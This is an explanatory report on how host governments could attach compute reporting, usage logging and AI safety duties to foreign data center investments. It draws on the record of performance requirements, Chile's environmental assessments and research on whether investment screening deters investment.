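# What host-country investment conditions teach about attaching safety obligations to data center deals

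## Conditions on foreign investment and the parties to a data center deal

Governments have long set conditions on foreign investment. A foreign company that wants to build a car plant, drill for oil or buy a telephone network may have to hire local workers, export part of what it makes or take a local partner, and in many countries it must first pass a security review. AI data centers raise the question of whether governments can also use such conditions to impose safety obligations. Suppose a foreign company offers to build a data center worth several billion dollars. The government wants the investment, but in return for its approval it also wants regular reports on the site's computing power and the largest jobs run there, records of each customer's use, and safety rules for the AI models that customers train. The company is also talking to two other countries and could build there instead.

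Governments compete for these projects because of the sums involved. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the United Nations' trade and development body, puts announced cross-border investment in AI infrastructure and related technologies at almost $350 billion in 2025, up from less than $50 billion in 2020. That is roughly a quarter of all greenfield investment announced worldwide in 2025 (greenfield means the investor builds a new facility instead of buying an existing business). US companies account for almost half of the AI investment since 2020, and the European Union is the largest recipient, with about 30 percent. These figures cover announced projects, some of which companies delay, shrink or cancel.

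### Performance requirements and screening

Foreign direct investment gives a company a lasting stake in a business abroad and real influence over its management. The company's own country is the home country, and the country receiving the investment is the host country. Someone who buys a few foreign shares only for the return is a portfolio investor, and governments mostly leave such purchases alone.

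UNCTAD's *Foreign Direct Investment and Performance Requirements* (2003) defines a performance requirement as a stipulation that obliges investors "to meet certain specified goals" in their operations in the host country. The goal may be to export a share of output, create a number of local jobs or use a minimum of locally made parts. Some requirements are mandatory, and investors must meet them to enter the country. Before 1990, for instance, India and Nigeria barred foreign companies from holding a majority of any investment, according to *Everyone's Doing It*, a review of performance requirements by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Other requirements are incentive-linked, meaning that investors have to meet them only to receive a benefit. A government that wants foreign manufacturers to do research locally usually makes this a condition of a tax break or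 a subsidy.

Incentive-linked requirements, which officials often call "voluntary," are voluntary for a company that would have come anyway, but a company whose project is profitable only with the tax break must accept them or give up the site. The distinction between mandatory and incentive-linked requirements still matters because trade and investment treaties restrict mandatory ones more tightly, and because incentive-linked ones are common. Moran and Pearson, whose 1987 work UNCTAD summarizes, surveyed 682 projects whose investors had applied for insurance from a US government agency. About 40 percent of the projects faced performance requirements, and almost two-thirds of those had requirements tied to an incentive.

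Investment screening, by contrast, is meant to protect national security. The government reviews a particular foreign investment, then clears it, clears it with conditions or blocks it. Fifty-two economies now do this, twice as many as in 2016, by UNCTAD's latest count. If the reviewing authority has doubts, the investor can often win approval by giving an undertaking, a binding promise about how it will own or run the business. In the United States this is usually called a mitigation agreement. The buyer of a European data hosting company might, for example, promise to keep certain data in Europe. The EU's revised screening law, whose text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes among its possible conditions cybersecurity protocols and a duty to store and process specific data inside the Union.

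The new EU regulation on screening foreign investment takes full effect on January 17, 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The new EU FDI screening regulation*. Member states must require prior approval when a foreign investor buys into critical digital infrastructure, but this obligation does not cover greenfield investments, such as a data center built from the ground up. Each state may choose to screen those too, so the same project could face a review in one member state but not in another.

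### Who owns the site, who runs it and who can see inside

In the classic case of foreign investment, one company owns the factory, employs the workers and sells the product, so the government knows which company to hold to its promises. A data center deal divides those roles among several companies, and the foreign company may not own much.

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows why it matters which party a condition covers. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the network, and SoftBank backs the venture. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and projects a capital cost of $37.9 billion by the time the full gigawatt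 is running in early 2028. If G42 does own the chips, a condition on foreign owners would not cover them, because G42 is a local company. A condition on operators would cover OpenAI and Oracle.

The usual division of ownership and knowledge looks like this, though one company often fills more than one role:

| Party | What it owns or controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power developer | The site, the buildings, the grid connection | Electricity use of the whole site, little about the computing |
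| Operator | The running of the hardware, and sometimes the chips | Who the customers are, what they rent, how hard the machines work |
| Chip supplier | The chip design and its software updates | Who bought the chips, usually little after delivery |
| Tenant | Its AI models, code and data | Everything about its own work |
| Lender | A claim on the assets or the income | Accounts, contracts, construction progress |
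| Host government | Permits, tax breaks, law on its own territory | What the law obliges the others to disclose |
| Home government | Export licenses, taxes, law that binds its own companies | License applications and whatever it can compel its companies to hand over |

Lenders and minority investors can negotiate for more than access to financial accounts. *Digital infrastructure* (2026), a review of investment screening practice by the law firm Freshfields, reports that screening authorities now treat extensive information rights and involvement in operations as signs of influence, even when the investor has no controlling stake. They ask who can access sensitive data and who could interrupt a service, as well as who owns the building.

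For the obligations at issue here, the operator has the most useful information of any party to the deal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies to work out what operators know. An operator already holds customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. Its billing records show what type of hardware each customer rented, how much and for how long, and its maintenance systems track power consumption and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues argue that an operator could probably use such data to tell whether a job is a large training run and to estimate how much compute (processing capacity) it used. A customer can fake some of the identity data but would find it very hard to alter the billing data.

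Cloud companies deliberately design their systems so that the operator cannot see the tenant's code and data. An operator could therefore report that a customer ran ten thousand chips for two months, but not whether the customer had tested the resulting model for dangerous abilities. A government that wants to know has to ask the tenant, which may have no office in the host country and no contract with its government. When an AI company runs its own data center, the operator can see this work, but there is no separate company to report on it.

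Chip suppliers could one day know and control more than they do now. Engineers have proposed chips that work only in an approved location, or that someone can switch off remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 feasibility study of such measures, warns that they would give control to the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, and predicts that importing countries will resist.

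A host government has authority over what happens on its territory, and a home government has authority over its own companies wherever they work, so both can have authority over the same data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with a reported AI use. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 percent of total value. These estimates are rough because they rely on announcements up to late 2024, use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and have no identified operator for 36 percent of the value. Even so, a host government that negotiates over a large AI site will often face an operator that is also subject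 to US authority.

Home governments do use that authority. Stargate UAE was arranged in "close coordination with the U.S. government," according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, and the deal included Emirati investment in US data centers. *สหรัฐคุมเข้มส่งออกชิป AI สะเทือนการลงทุน Data Center ของจีนในไทย* (Post Today, 2026) describes a new US rule that, in November 2026, required data centers in Thailand and four other countries to obtain an American license before offering advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Conditional exemptions could give US cloud companies an advantage over other operators in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that President Trump then threatened "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data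 centers abroad. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. If he carries out the threat, the home country will have settled the matter for some host governments before their own conditions come up.

### Economic conditions and safety conditions

Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large computing clusters or large training runs. A government might want these reports so that it knows what its territory hosts before anything goes wrong. Logging is a duty to keep records of who used which capacity, when and how much, so that investigators can trace an attack or an accident to a customer. The operator can keep the logs to itself until an authority with legal grounds asks for them, whereas reports go to the government routinely. A safety duty is a duty to test, secure or monitor AI models, or to report incidents involving them. It may prevent harm, for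 example by making it harder for thieves to copy a powerful model.

Performance requirements have mostly had aims other than safety. The 2003 UNCTAD study lists industrial growth, jobs, exports, technology transfer and regional development among them, and IISD describes such requirements as an attempt to "wring domestic benefits from investment." Data centers already face similar demands. *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* (Collins, 2026) reports that the British government is considering whether to impose such a requirement. The people who would bear its costs live in the same country as those who would benefit.

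Some conditions guard against harm. Since 1997 Chile has required an environmental impact assessment for new investment projects, and investment screening is meant to protect national security. In both cases the harm would fall mainly on the host, whereas a badly secured AI model can harm people in other countries. A company from one country can train the model in a second, thieves from a third can steal it, and the victims of a cyberattack that uses it can live anywhere. If the host government attaches safety obligations to a data center deal, it pays for the inspectors, uses up bargaining power that could have secured jobs or cheaper electricity, and risks losing the investor, while the rest of the world gets most of the protection.

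Suppose a country has 1 percent of the world's population and would suffer 1 percent of any damage. A safety duty that prevents $10 billion of expected damage worldwide is then worth $100 million to that country. If the duty costs the country $200 million, including the risk of losing the investment, a government that considers only national costs and benefits will reject it, even though the worldwide benefit is fifty times the cost.

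In practice, hosts have some reasons of their own to impose safety obligations. A government does not want attackers to work from servers on its soil, and logs would help it find them. A site that holds valuable models also attracts spies and thieves, and the host's police and power grid have to deal with the consequences. Other governments share the benefit, so they have some reason to share the cost or adopt the same duty. Heim and colleagues say the success of their oversight proposal depends on other countries joining in, since they expect AI work to move to places with less oversight if only a few countries act.

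If a hiring quota drives a factory abroad, the host loses the investment and another country gains it. The same happens when a safety duty drives a data center abroad, but the risk moves too, possibly to a place where nobody is keeping records.

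## Whether performance requirements achieved their aims

Governments have attached performance requirements to foreign investment for long enough to leave a record of results, but the record is hard to interpret because a company that meets a requirement might have done the same thing without it. If a carmaker required to export 30 percent of its output already planned to export half, the government can report full compliance with a rule that changed nothing. To judge a requirement, researchers have to estimate what the company would otherwise have done. Few older studies managed this, but some newer ones have.

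### How many companies faced requirements

The broadest count comes from the US government, which in 1982 collected data on 17,213 foreign affiliates of American companies outside banking. (An affiliate is a business abroad that a company owns or partly owns.) According to UNCTAD, 7.6 percent had to employ local workers, 4.3 percent faced a cap on the American parent's share of ownership, and 3.6 percent had to transfer technology. Requirements to export a minimum amount, limit imports, buy local parts, or balance imports with exports each applied to about 1.5 percent. At most, a little more than a fifth of the affiliates faced any of these seven requirements.

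The figure in Moran and Pearson's survey is much higher, at 40 percent, probably because the survey covered investors applying for government insurance. These investors tend to invest in riskier countries, and developing countries imposed more requirements than rich ones did. Rates also varied by industry. In a 1982 study by the US International Trade Commission, 41 percent of American car affiliates abroad faced requirements, against 12 percent in chemicals. Much of the evidence on whether requirements work therefore comes from the car industry.

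Requirements tied to an incentive are harder to judge. If a government requires a company to export and also pays it to, the payment rather than the requirement may have caused the exports. In the 1980s, Guisinger and co-authors examined 74 projects in food processing, cars, computers and petrochemicals. Thirty-eight faced trade-related requirements, and every company that faced one also received an incentive. Some of the requirements were not binding. The researchers saw some changes in trade patterns but could not tell what had caused them.

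Most governments have since cut back their performance requirements. In India, 33 percent of foreign investment approvals carried requirements in 1991 and about 9 percent in 2000. The European Round Table, an association of large companies, scored 27 mostly developing economies from 0 to 6 for the requirements that remained, and the average fell from 1.61 in 1992 to 0.82 in 1999. China's score fell only from 4 to 3.5. Treaties and competition for investment explain much of the decline, but some requirements ended because they had achieved their aims. Malaysia, for example, relaxed its hiring rules once companies had met the stated goals.

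### Exports

Thailand's car industry is one of the clearest successes. From 1969 the government required foreign carmakers to use a minimum share of Thai parts, which it raised from 25 to 54 percent by 1983. The rule created a domestic parts industry, but the carmakers exported almost nothing and blamed the poor quality of Thai components. In 1985 the government began to push for exports. Companies that sold mainly in Thailand had to be at least 51 percent Thai-owned, but foreign investors could keep majority control of companies that exported more than half of their output. In 2001 Thailand exported 170,000 vehicles, more than any other Asian country except Japan and South Korea, according to *Performance Requirements as Tools of Development Policy* (Kumar 2003).

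This sequence suggests that the export condition mattered, since the rule on parts had not produced exports by itself. But the 2001 figure came sixteen years after the new policy, and nobody can observe what Japanese carmakers would have done in Thailand without that policy. Thai parts makers had also started to win foreign customers on their own.

India offers a better test because its requirements ended. In the 1990s the government required foreign carmakers that sold cars in India to earn foreign currency through exports. Ford was reluctant to buy Indian parts for its factories elsewhere because it expected poor quality. It found the parts were good, and after a team visited suppliers in 2000 it set up two ventures to handle its purchases. DaimlerChrysler built more than 20 joint ventures to make parts for its German plants. Exports continued after the government abolished the rule, so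 companies were not exporting only because they had to. UNCTAD concludes that they had discovered a profitable business they had overlooked. India was also opening its economy at the time, so some of them might have discovered it without the rule.

India had less success with export incentives. Its export zones, which gave companies concessions in return for selling abroad, did little to attract foreign exporters.

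A requirement can easily get credit for something that was already going to happen, and Malaysia's electronics industry is an example. The government required exports in return for tax breaks or full foreign ownership, and Malaysia came to supply 10 percent of the world market for electronic components. But the electronics companies had come to Malaysia to supply the world market. The incentives may have drawn more of them, but the export requirement added little to what they already intended to do.

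Chile paid for new kinds of exports. From 1985 an exporter could claim 3, 5 or 10 percent of a shipment's value in cash if imported inputs made up no more than half of the product and Chile's total exports of the product were still small. The subsidy ended automatically once those total exports passed a threshold. More than 2,200 companies, 37 percent of Chile's exporters, used the scheme, at an average cost of $120 million a year. Between 1985 and 1995 the number of products Chile exported rose from 1,437 to 3,647. Two independent studies credit the scheme with bringing in more exporters, especially small ones, but nobody has made a careful statistical estimate of its effect.

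Kumar studied affiliates of US and Japanese companies in 74 countries and seven branches of manufacturing between 1982 and 1994. The study used a model of where companies locate production to test whether export requirements were associated with affiliates making a larger share of their sales abroad. The requirements were associated with a larger share of sales to third countries, meaning countries other than the host and the company's home country. Such models can adjust only for measured differences between countries, and countries able to impose export requirements may be attractive export bases for other reasons. Kumar also argues that developing countries should keep these tools.

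### Local parts

A local content requirement obliges a company to buy or make a minimum share of its inputs in the host country. Kumar found that affiliates facing such requirements produced more of their value locally, and a separate study of Japanese electronics companies in 24 countries found the same. But companies can comply without a competitive local industry developing. IISD judges that these requirements have failed more often than they have succeeded.

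In the early 1980s the Indian government required Maruti-Suzuki, its joint venture with the Japanese carmaker Suzuki, to reach 75 percent local content within five years. The parts Suzuki needed were not available in India, so it helped Indian companies make components to its designs, set up joint ventures with several of them, and prompted some of its Japanese suppliers to do the same. A cluster of parts makers grew up around the factory near Delhi. When other foreign carmakers arrived in the 1990s, suppliers were already in place, and by 2002 Ford's Indian cars had 74 percent local content and Honda's about 78 percent.

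Chile also used local content rules to build a car industry, with worse results. From 1985 it gave tax and tariff benefits to companies that assembled cars in the country, at a cost of at least $224 million between 1986 and 1998. In 1989 the industry employed 642 people in two companies. Spread evenly over the thirteen years, the cost was about $27,000 a year for each of those jobs. The factories made an average of 17,060 vehicles a year in 2000 and 2001, after Chile had phased out the benefits, compared with 12,293 a year between 1985 and 1994.

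The size of the target can also decide the outcome. Brazil uses local content as one of three criteria when it awards oil rights, and the share that bidders promised rose from 25 percent to almost 80 percent in a decade. Promises are easier to raise than actual purchases, but Brazil also had Petrobras, a large state-controlled oil company that worked with local suppliers. Under a Nigerian draft law, the oil industry's local content was to rise from 2 percent in 2009 to 35.5 percent in 2010 and 70 percent by 2013. IISD advises setting targets that are difficult for suppliers but achievable.

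Rich countries have obtained similar results through trade rules. In 1989 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, decided to exempt computer chips from a 14 percent tariff only if their main manufacturing stage took place in Europe. Seven of the ten largest US producers then built plants there, although production cost more than in Asia or the United States. Kumar counts 22 new plants within two years. The speed of the response and the higher costs make it unlikely that the companies would have built on that scale without the rule.

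### Jobs, training and research

Hiring requirements have had some of the clearest targets. Malaysia made companies hire Bumiputera workers (Malays and other indigenous groups), and South Africa imposed employment and training requirements to reduce inequalities left by apartheid. The makeup of the workforce changed in both countries, though much less among managers. Ireland instead offered grants, and officials judged each application mainly by its cost per job. When they later checked on companies, they usually looked at the number of jobs.

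Training worked better when the company wanted the skills. Malaysia and South Africa set up skills funds that businesses had to pay into, and UNCTAD credits the funds with steady improvements in skills that employers needed. Malaysia also let companies deduct training costs twice from their taxable income, but this seems to have achieved less because too much paperwork put companies off.

Requirements to carry out research have mostly disappointed. From 1986, India required some companies to set up a research unit or hire an Indian research institution within two years of approval. The demands were modest, such as spending 1 percent of sales on research, and officials did not check systematically whether companies met them. Chile, Malaysia and South Africa offered incentives for research, often with little effect. IISD explains that companies tended to pass up these incentives because a good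 laboratory needs skilled local staff, and where such staff are scarce, the laboratory often costs more than the government offers.

Another problem with incentives is that they may go to companies that would have invested anyway. By the early 2000s, a Chilean program for high-technology investment counted twelve international companies, including Motorola and General Electric, with new projects worth less than $120 million in total. Only 40 percent of the companies had received financial incentives, and some of those might have invested without them.

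### Technology transfer and joint ventures

Many governments want foreign technology above all, but few have directly required companies to transfer it. South Africa did so as a condition of an investment grant, and its officials told researchers that the scheme had not brought the technology they hoped for. Technology transfer is harder to verify than job creation, which officials can check against a payroll. To judge whether a transfer has happened, they have to know what technical knowledge the company has, which part of it would be useful locally, and whether local engineers have learned it.

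Blomström and co-authors, whose work UNCTAD summarizes, compared how much technology US affiliates in 33 host countries imported from the United States. The more a country relied on performance requirements, the less technology its affiliates imported. Affiliates in countries with better education and stronger competition imported more. This is evidence against the requirements, but governments may have imposed them where companies were already bringing little technology. The link also did not hold for technology built into machinery.

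Joint venture requirements make a foreign company share ownership with a local partner, which the government hopes will learn by working alongside it. Moran found that the technology in mandatory joint ventures was on average three to ten years behind the industry's leading edge, and that local staff received only a fraction of the training given in wholly owned affiliates. The comparison probably overstates the harm done by the rule itself, because governments often impose joint ventures on companies that want to sell in a protected local market, where older products still sell. But a company also has reason to hold back its best technology if the partner may become a competitor.

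*Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical paper applied to Chinese cars, examines when a company will share technology. In its model, partners who place more weight on future profits can sustain more technology transfer, because continued cooperation is worth more to them than breaking the arrangement. Volkswagen's venture with the Shanghai carmaker SAIC, which dates from 1984, fits this pattern. A government that wants technology transfer to continue therefore needs to convince the company that the deal will last.

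Some forced partnerships had too little to offer. Of about 50 agricultural joint ventures set up in Nigeria in the mid-1980s, only 10 were still viable in 1990, according to an earlier survey cited by IISD. In Malaysia, some foreign investors could not find a Bumiputera partner with money to invest, so state development corporations took the shares. This met the ownership target, but the shares went to a government agency instead of a local partner who was meant to learn from the investor.

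South Korea is the usual counterexample. It did not allow majority foreign ownership until 1997 and bought most of its technology through licenses, minority foreign stakes and joint ventures, yet Samsung, LG and Hyundai became global competitors. Kumar treats this as evidence that a host can learn more from a partnership than from a technically superior factory wholly owned by foreigners. But in the late 1980s, 60 to 70 percent of Korean electronics exports were goods that Korean companies made for foreign brands. These customers taught their suppliers production methods and quality control, though no ownership rule required them to.

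The best data come from China's car industry. In the early 1980s, joint ventures there mostly assembled cars from imported kits, and little technology was transferred. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required research centers and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50 percent, a cap it lifted in 2022. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) measures what the Chinese partners learned by using the fact that many of them also build cars under their own brands, separately from the joint venture.

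If joint-venture partners learn from each other, the Chinese company's own cars should come to share the particular strengths of the venture's cars. BMW's venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with First Auto Works makes fuel-efficient cars. The researchers therefore tested whether Brilliance's own cars had better engines than those of other Chinese carmakers, and whether First Auto Works' own cars used less fuel. They had quality ratings for nearly every model produced in China from 2001 to 2014. They compared each model's strengths and weaknesses rather than its overall quality, so the result did not depend on whether foreign companies had chosen the best Chinese partners.

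The partners' cars did become more alike. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on the same aspect than other Chinese cars did. Bai and colleagues checked other explanations. The pattern held for ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew too little about passenger cars to choose a partner for its engines or its fuel economy. It also held for partners in different provinces and grew stronger as the ventures aged. Much of the knowledge seems to have spread through shared parts suppliers and through engineers who moved between the companies.

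The effect was small, however, accounting for 8.3 percent of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars. Malfunction rates in Chinese-brand cars fell by more than 75 percent over the same years, mostly from other causes, which may include knowledge spreading from the foreign carmakers to the whole industry. An earlier version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), estimated that the gain in quality raised the partners' sales by 0.9 to 3.9 percent between 2007 and 2014. The comparison takes the models that foreign companies brought to China as given, so the results would not show any loss from the rule leading them to keep better models at home.

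Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, looked beyond cars, using government data on companies across China. They found that foreign investors picked partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than other Chinese companies, so a simple comparison would credit the joint venture with strengths the partner already had. The researchers therefore matched each partner with a similar company that had no foreign partner and tracked how each changed over time. The partners still gained, though less than the joint ventures themselves. Other Chinese companies in the same industry also gained.

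Those results support joint ventures more than they support requiring them. *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (2019), a later summary of the same research, estimates that other Chinese companies learned about as much from factories that foreigners owned outright as from joint ventures, with each accounting for around 10 percent of Chinese companies' productivity growth between 1998 and 2007. After China eased its joint venture requirements on entering the World Trade Organization in 2001, the benefits that spread from joint ventures to other companies in the industry grew. The paper suggests that foreign companies shared more once China had committed itself to international rules.

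Two further studies of that reform indicate that the old rule had held companies back. Liang, Lovely and Zhang (2025) describe a shift from joint ventures to wholly owned affiliates as the most common way for foreigners to enter China. Eppinger (2019), in *Optimal Ownership and Firm Performance*, found that companies that reorganized their ownership when the limits eased raised their output by up to 34 percent within two years. A host that forces companies to share ownership may therefore gain some knowledge but lose some production.

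Foreign carmakers modernized the cars on China's roads, but the emissions controls and fuel-saving technology in those cars lagged considerably behind European, Japanese and American levels, according to Gallagher's *Foreign Technology in China's Automobile Industry*. This older finding about the joint ventures may be the most relevant one for safety conditions. Car buyers notice a better engine but gain little from cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefits other people. Likewise, most data center customers will not pay extra for precautions that protect strangers, so a government that wants those precautions probably has to ask for them specifically.

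### Chile's environmental assessments

Chile's environmental assessment rule is the closest match among these cases to a safety condition. It specifically required investors to prevent harm and offered them no tax break for doing so. It applied to both domestic and foreign investors, so a foreign company could not avoid it by selling the project to a local one.

The rule requires at least a short statement for any project that might affect the environment, so that officials can check whether the plan meets existing standards. A project needs a full study if it may endanger health, damage natural resources, change how local people live, stand in a protected area, or alter a landscape or heritage site. The study must predict the effects, describe what could go wrong, and include a plan to reduce the risks. A national commission and its regional branches then decide.

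By the early 2000s the authorities had approved 3,419 projects worth $47.6 billion and rejected 185 worth $1.1 billion, or about 5 percent of the projects but only 2 percent of the money. The average rejected project was worth about $6 million, less than half the average for approved ones. Either large investors prepared better plans or officials were more reluctant to turn them away, but the totals do not show which. They also do not show how many projects companies redesigned before applying, which could be the rule's largest effect, or whether companies kept their promises after approval.

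UNCTAD found no sign that the full studies had deterred new investment. Business groups complained that the rules were too general and left officials too much discretion, and they wanted to abolish the short statement and keep only the full study. Mining accounted for $17 billion of the $49 billion in proposals, and mining companies have to go where the ore is, so the apparent lack of deterrence may be due more to Chile's copper than to the rule.

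### What the successes had in common

The requirements that worked usually had a target that officials could measure, such as a share of output or a number of workers. The investor usually got something in return, local companies or workers were able to do what the rule demanded, and the government could withhold something the investor wanted. Thailand's export policy met all four conditions. It set a 50 percent export threshold and offered majority control as the reward, and the country had a parts industry and a home market that carmakers wanted to enter. Technology transfer requirements usually lacked a measurable target, and research requirements often lacked local companies or workers able to do the research.

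Other cases fit this pattern less well. India's research rule set a measurable target, and the government could withhold access to a large market, but officials did not check compliance. Electronics companies in Malaysia met their export requirements, even though they could have gone to other countries, because they already planned to export. Those requirements succeeded only in the sense that the outcome matched the target.

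The Chinese car industry fits this pattern worst. The government had a clear ownership rule and the fastest-growing car market in the world, and local companies did learn. Yet a study republished in The East is Read's *When China's Industrial Policy Works* counts cars as a failure of catch-up and high-speed trains as a success, and explains the difference by how well the agency in charge coordinated policy. The verdict on cars is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in malfunctions, unless catching up means matching foreign rivals rather than just narrowing the gap. *How Local China Built the EV Boom*, by Lu and Ma, attributes much of China's later boom in electric cars to local governments that had been shut out of the joint ventures and turned to private companies instead.

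Chile's environmental rule screened out projects without offering investors any reward. The government needed only the power to refuse a permit and officials who could judge a plan. The rule did not require local industry to learn anything, whereas many research and technology requirements failed because they did. Compute reporting and logging also do not require local industry to learn, and their targets are measurable because they draw on records that operators already keep. Unlike the Chilean rule, these obligations last as long as the data center runs, so a single decision before construction would not be enough.

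Investors also had to want something that only the host could provide. UNCTAD found that governments imposed mandatory requirements mainly on companies that came for natural resources or local customers, and rarely on factories that made goods for export, because those could go elsewhere. A data center that serves customers worldwide is somewhat like an export factory, but it needs a great deal of electricity, so a country with spare power is in a position closer to Chile's.

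## How much investment the conditions deterred

The companies in these cases accepted a condition and invested. Others may have gone elsewhere because of the same condition, in which case the host lost whatever they would have built. Economists have recently tried to estimate such losses, mainly for investment screening, and their estimates range from no visible effect to a loss of more than a third.

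### Why deterrence is hard to measure

*Who's Afraid of Foreign Investment Screening?* (Bencivelli, Faubert and colleagues, 2023) collects official figures for 2021 and 2022. British authorities reviewed 766 investments in a year and blocked five. These counts leave out investments that were never proposed, such as those a company dropped after a first talk with a lawyer, so screening may have deterred more investment than the five blocked deals suggest.

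Total foreign investment is not much help either. The usual statistic is a net figure, new investment minus what foreigners pulled out, so it can be negative, as Britain's was in one of those years, at minus $71 billion. A few very large deals can change it so much from one year to the next that the effect of a change in screening law is hard to detect.

Comparing strict countries with lenient ones is also an imperfect way to measure how much investment the rules deterred. Bencivelli and colleagues scored the screening laws of advanced economies from 0 (open) to 1 (restrictive), based on which investors and sectors a law covers, how large a purchase triggers a review, the review procedure and the penalties. They found no systematic link between a country's score and the foreign investment it received. Australia and Canada have some of the strictest laws, yet their inflows averaged nearly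 3 percent of national income from 2015 to 2021, about the same share as in Portugal, which has one of the most lenient.

The finding shows that a country can screen strictly and still attract plenty of investment. Screening may still deter some investment, since Australia and Canada attract a lot of mining investment but might have received even more without their laws. Governments also tend to tighten screening when many foreign buyers are already arriving. Among the countries in the index, those with more Chinese content in what they consume and more patents per person had stricter laws. A simple comparison therefore tends to understate how much investment strict laws deter, because the countries that adopt them were already attractive to investors.

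### Foreign acquisitions

Eichenauer and Wang (2024), in *Mild Deglobalization*, reduced this problem by comparing industries as well as countries. They counted foreign acquisitions, including purchases of small stakes, in 43 EU and OECD countries (the OECD is a group of mostly rich economies) from 2007 to 2022. They also recorded when each country began screening investments in each of 35 sensitive sectors for security risks. The number of countries screening at least one sector rose from 11 in 2007 to 31 in 2022. The main analysis left out industries that no country screened, such as hairdressing, because they differ too much from screened industries such as arms manufacturing.

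The researchers used a method called a triple difference. Suppose a country starts to screen foreign purchases of energy companies but not of food companies. Foreign purchases of its energy companies then fall by 10 percent and those of its food companies by 4 percent, perhaps because the whole economy is slowing, so energy does 6 points worse than food. Over the same period, energy does 6 points better than food in countries that did not change their rules. Screening would then account for a fall of about 12 percent in energy deals. Because countries adopted screening in different years, the researchers could make many such comparisons at once.

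In newly screened industries, the number of foreign acquisitions fell by an estimated 11.7 percent across all 43 countries and 16.0 percent across European countries that screened at least one industry. That is 20 to 27 fewer deals per country. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower one runs from a fall of about 1 percent to a fall of about 21 percent.

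Two checks support the result. Before screening began, acquisitions followed the same trend in the affected industries as in the others. Deals among members of the EU and its close trading partners, which are mostly exempt from screening, did not fall. The result could still be biased, because a controversial takeover can both prompt a government to start screening and deter other buyers. The method also overstates the host's loss when a buyer gives up on a company in the screening country and buys one in a comparison country instead, because it counts both a loss in the first and a gain in the second.

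The fall in deals came in the year a country adopted screening and the year after, then faded. Lawyers may have learned how officials apply the rules, and investors may have noticed that officials approve nearly every deal. The later estimates are also less precise, because many countries adopted screening too recently to have a long record. Eichenauer and Wang saw no rebound in later years, which suggests that buyers cancelled some of the missing deals instead of postponing them.

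Screening also shifted deals toward larger stakes. Across the 43 countries, purchases of less than half of a company fell by about 27 percent, purchases of a majority short of full ownership rose by about 19 percent, and full takeovers stayed level. Bencivelli and colleagues had expected some investors to buy smaller stakes instead, to stay below the size that triggers a review. Screening mainly deterred small deals, since the total value of deals showed no clear change, though Eichenauer and Wang had to fill in many missing values with industry medians.

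Their explanation is that legal work costs roughly the same for small and large purchases, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of small ones. But a 2018 French government assessment found that about 90 percent of foreign buyers hired outside advisers, at a cost of around 3.5 to 4 percent of the deal's value. If fees rise with the size of the deal, fixed costs explain only part of the difference. Small investors may also have more alternatives.

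Deals involving American investors fell by 17.6 to 24.7 percent, while the fall in other deals was too small to distinguish from chance. The drop in American deals matters for AI data centers because American companies operate many of them abroad. But Eichenauer and Wang suspect that many of the American buyers were financial investors looking for a return, who can easily buy something else. A cloud company that needs capacity near its customers has fewer alternatives.

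### Deterrence that governments want

Some of the missing deals are ones the government hoped to prevent. A buyer who wants a defense supplier's secrets may stay away once a security review is certain, in which case the screening law has worked without blocking anyone. Eichenauer and Wang list this as one of four ways screening reduces deals. The others are outright prohibition, withdrawal during the review, and harmless deals that investors never attempt because of the cost or the uncertainty. Their method measures the combined effect of all four.

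They think much of the deterred investment was harmless, because few deals were blocked and small purchases fell most. They argue that prohibition and intended deterrence should affect small and large deals alike. That argument is not conclusive, since a hostile investor might prefer a small stake that attracts less attention. But other evidence supports their view. Companies submitted almost 1,800 investments to EU governments in 2020, and about four-fifths did not need a formal review, so many companies evidently could not tell whether the law applied to them.

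Investment losses caused by confusion about a condition are easier to avoid than those caused by the condition itself. *Perspectives on the Economic Effects of FDI and Investment Screening*, from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, recommends screening a narrow list of sectors through a quick, transparent and confidential review.

Some deterrence would be welcome for a safety duty, too. The host may prefer to lose an operator that stays away because it does not want to record who uses its machines. An estimate based on the number of projects gives that loss the same weight as the loss of a careful operator that disliked the paperwork.

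### Venture capital and total investment

Screening affects venture capital funds both when they buy stakes in young companies and when they try to sell those stakes to foreign companies for a profit. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) applies the triple-difference method to venture capital deals in Europe from 2007 to 2022. It estimates that investors would have made about 2,000 more cross-border deals if governments had not introduced screening. The screened sectors saw about 7,200 deals, so the shortfall is roughly 22 percent of the total expected without screening.

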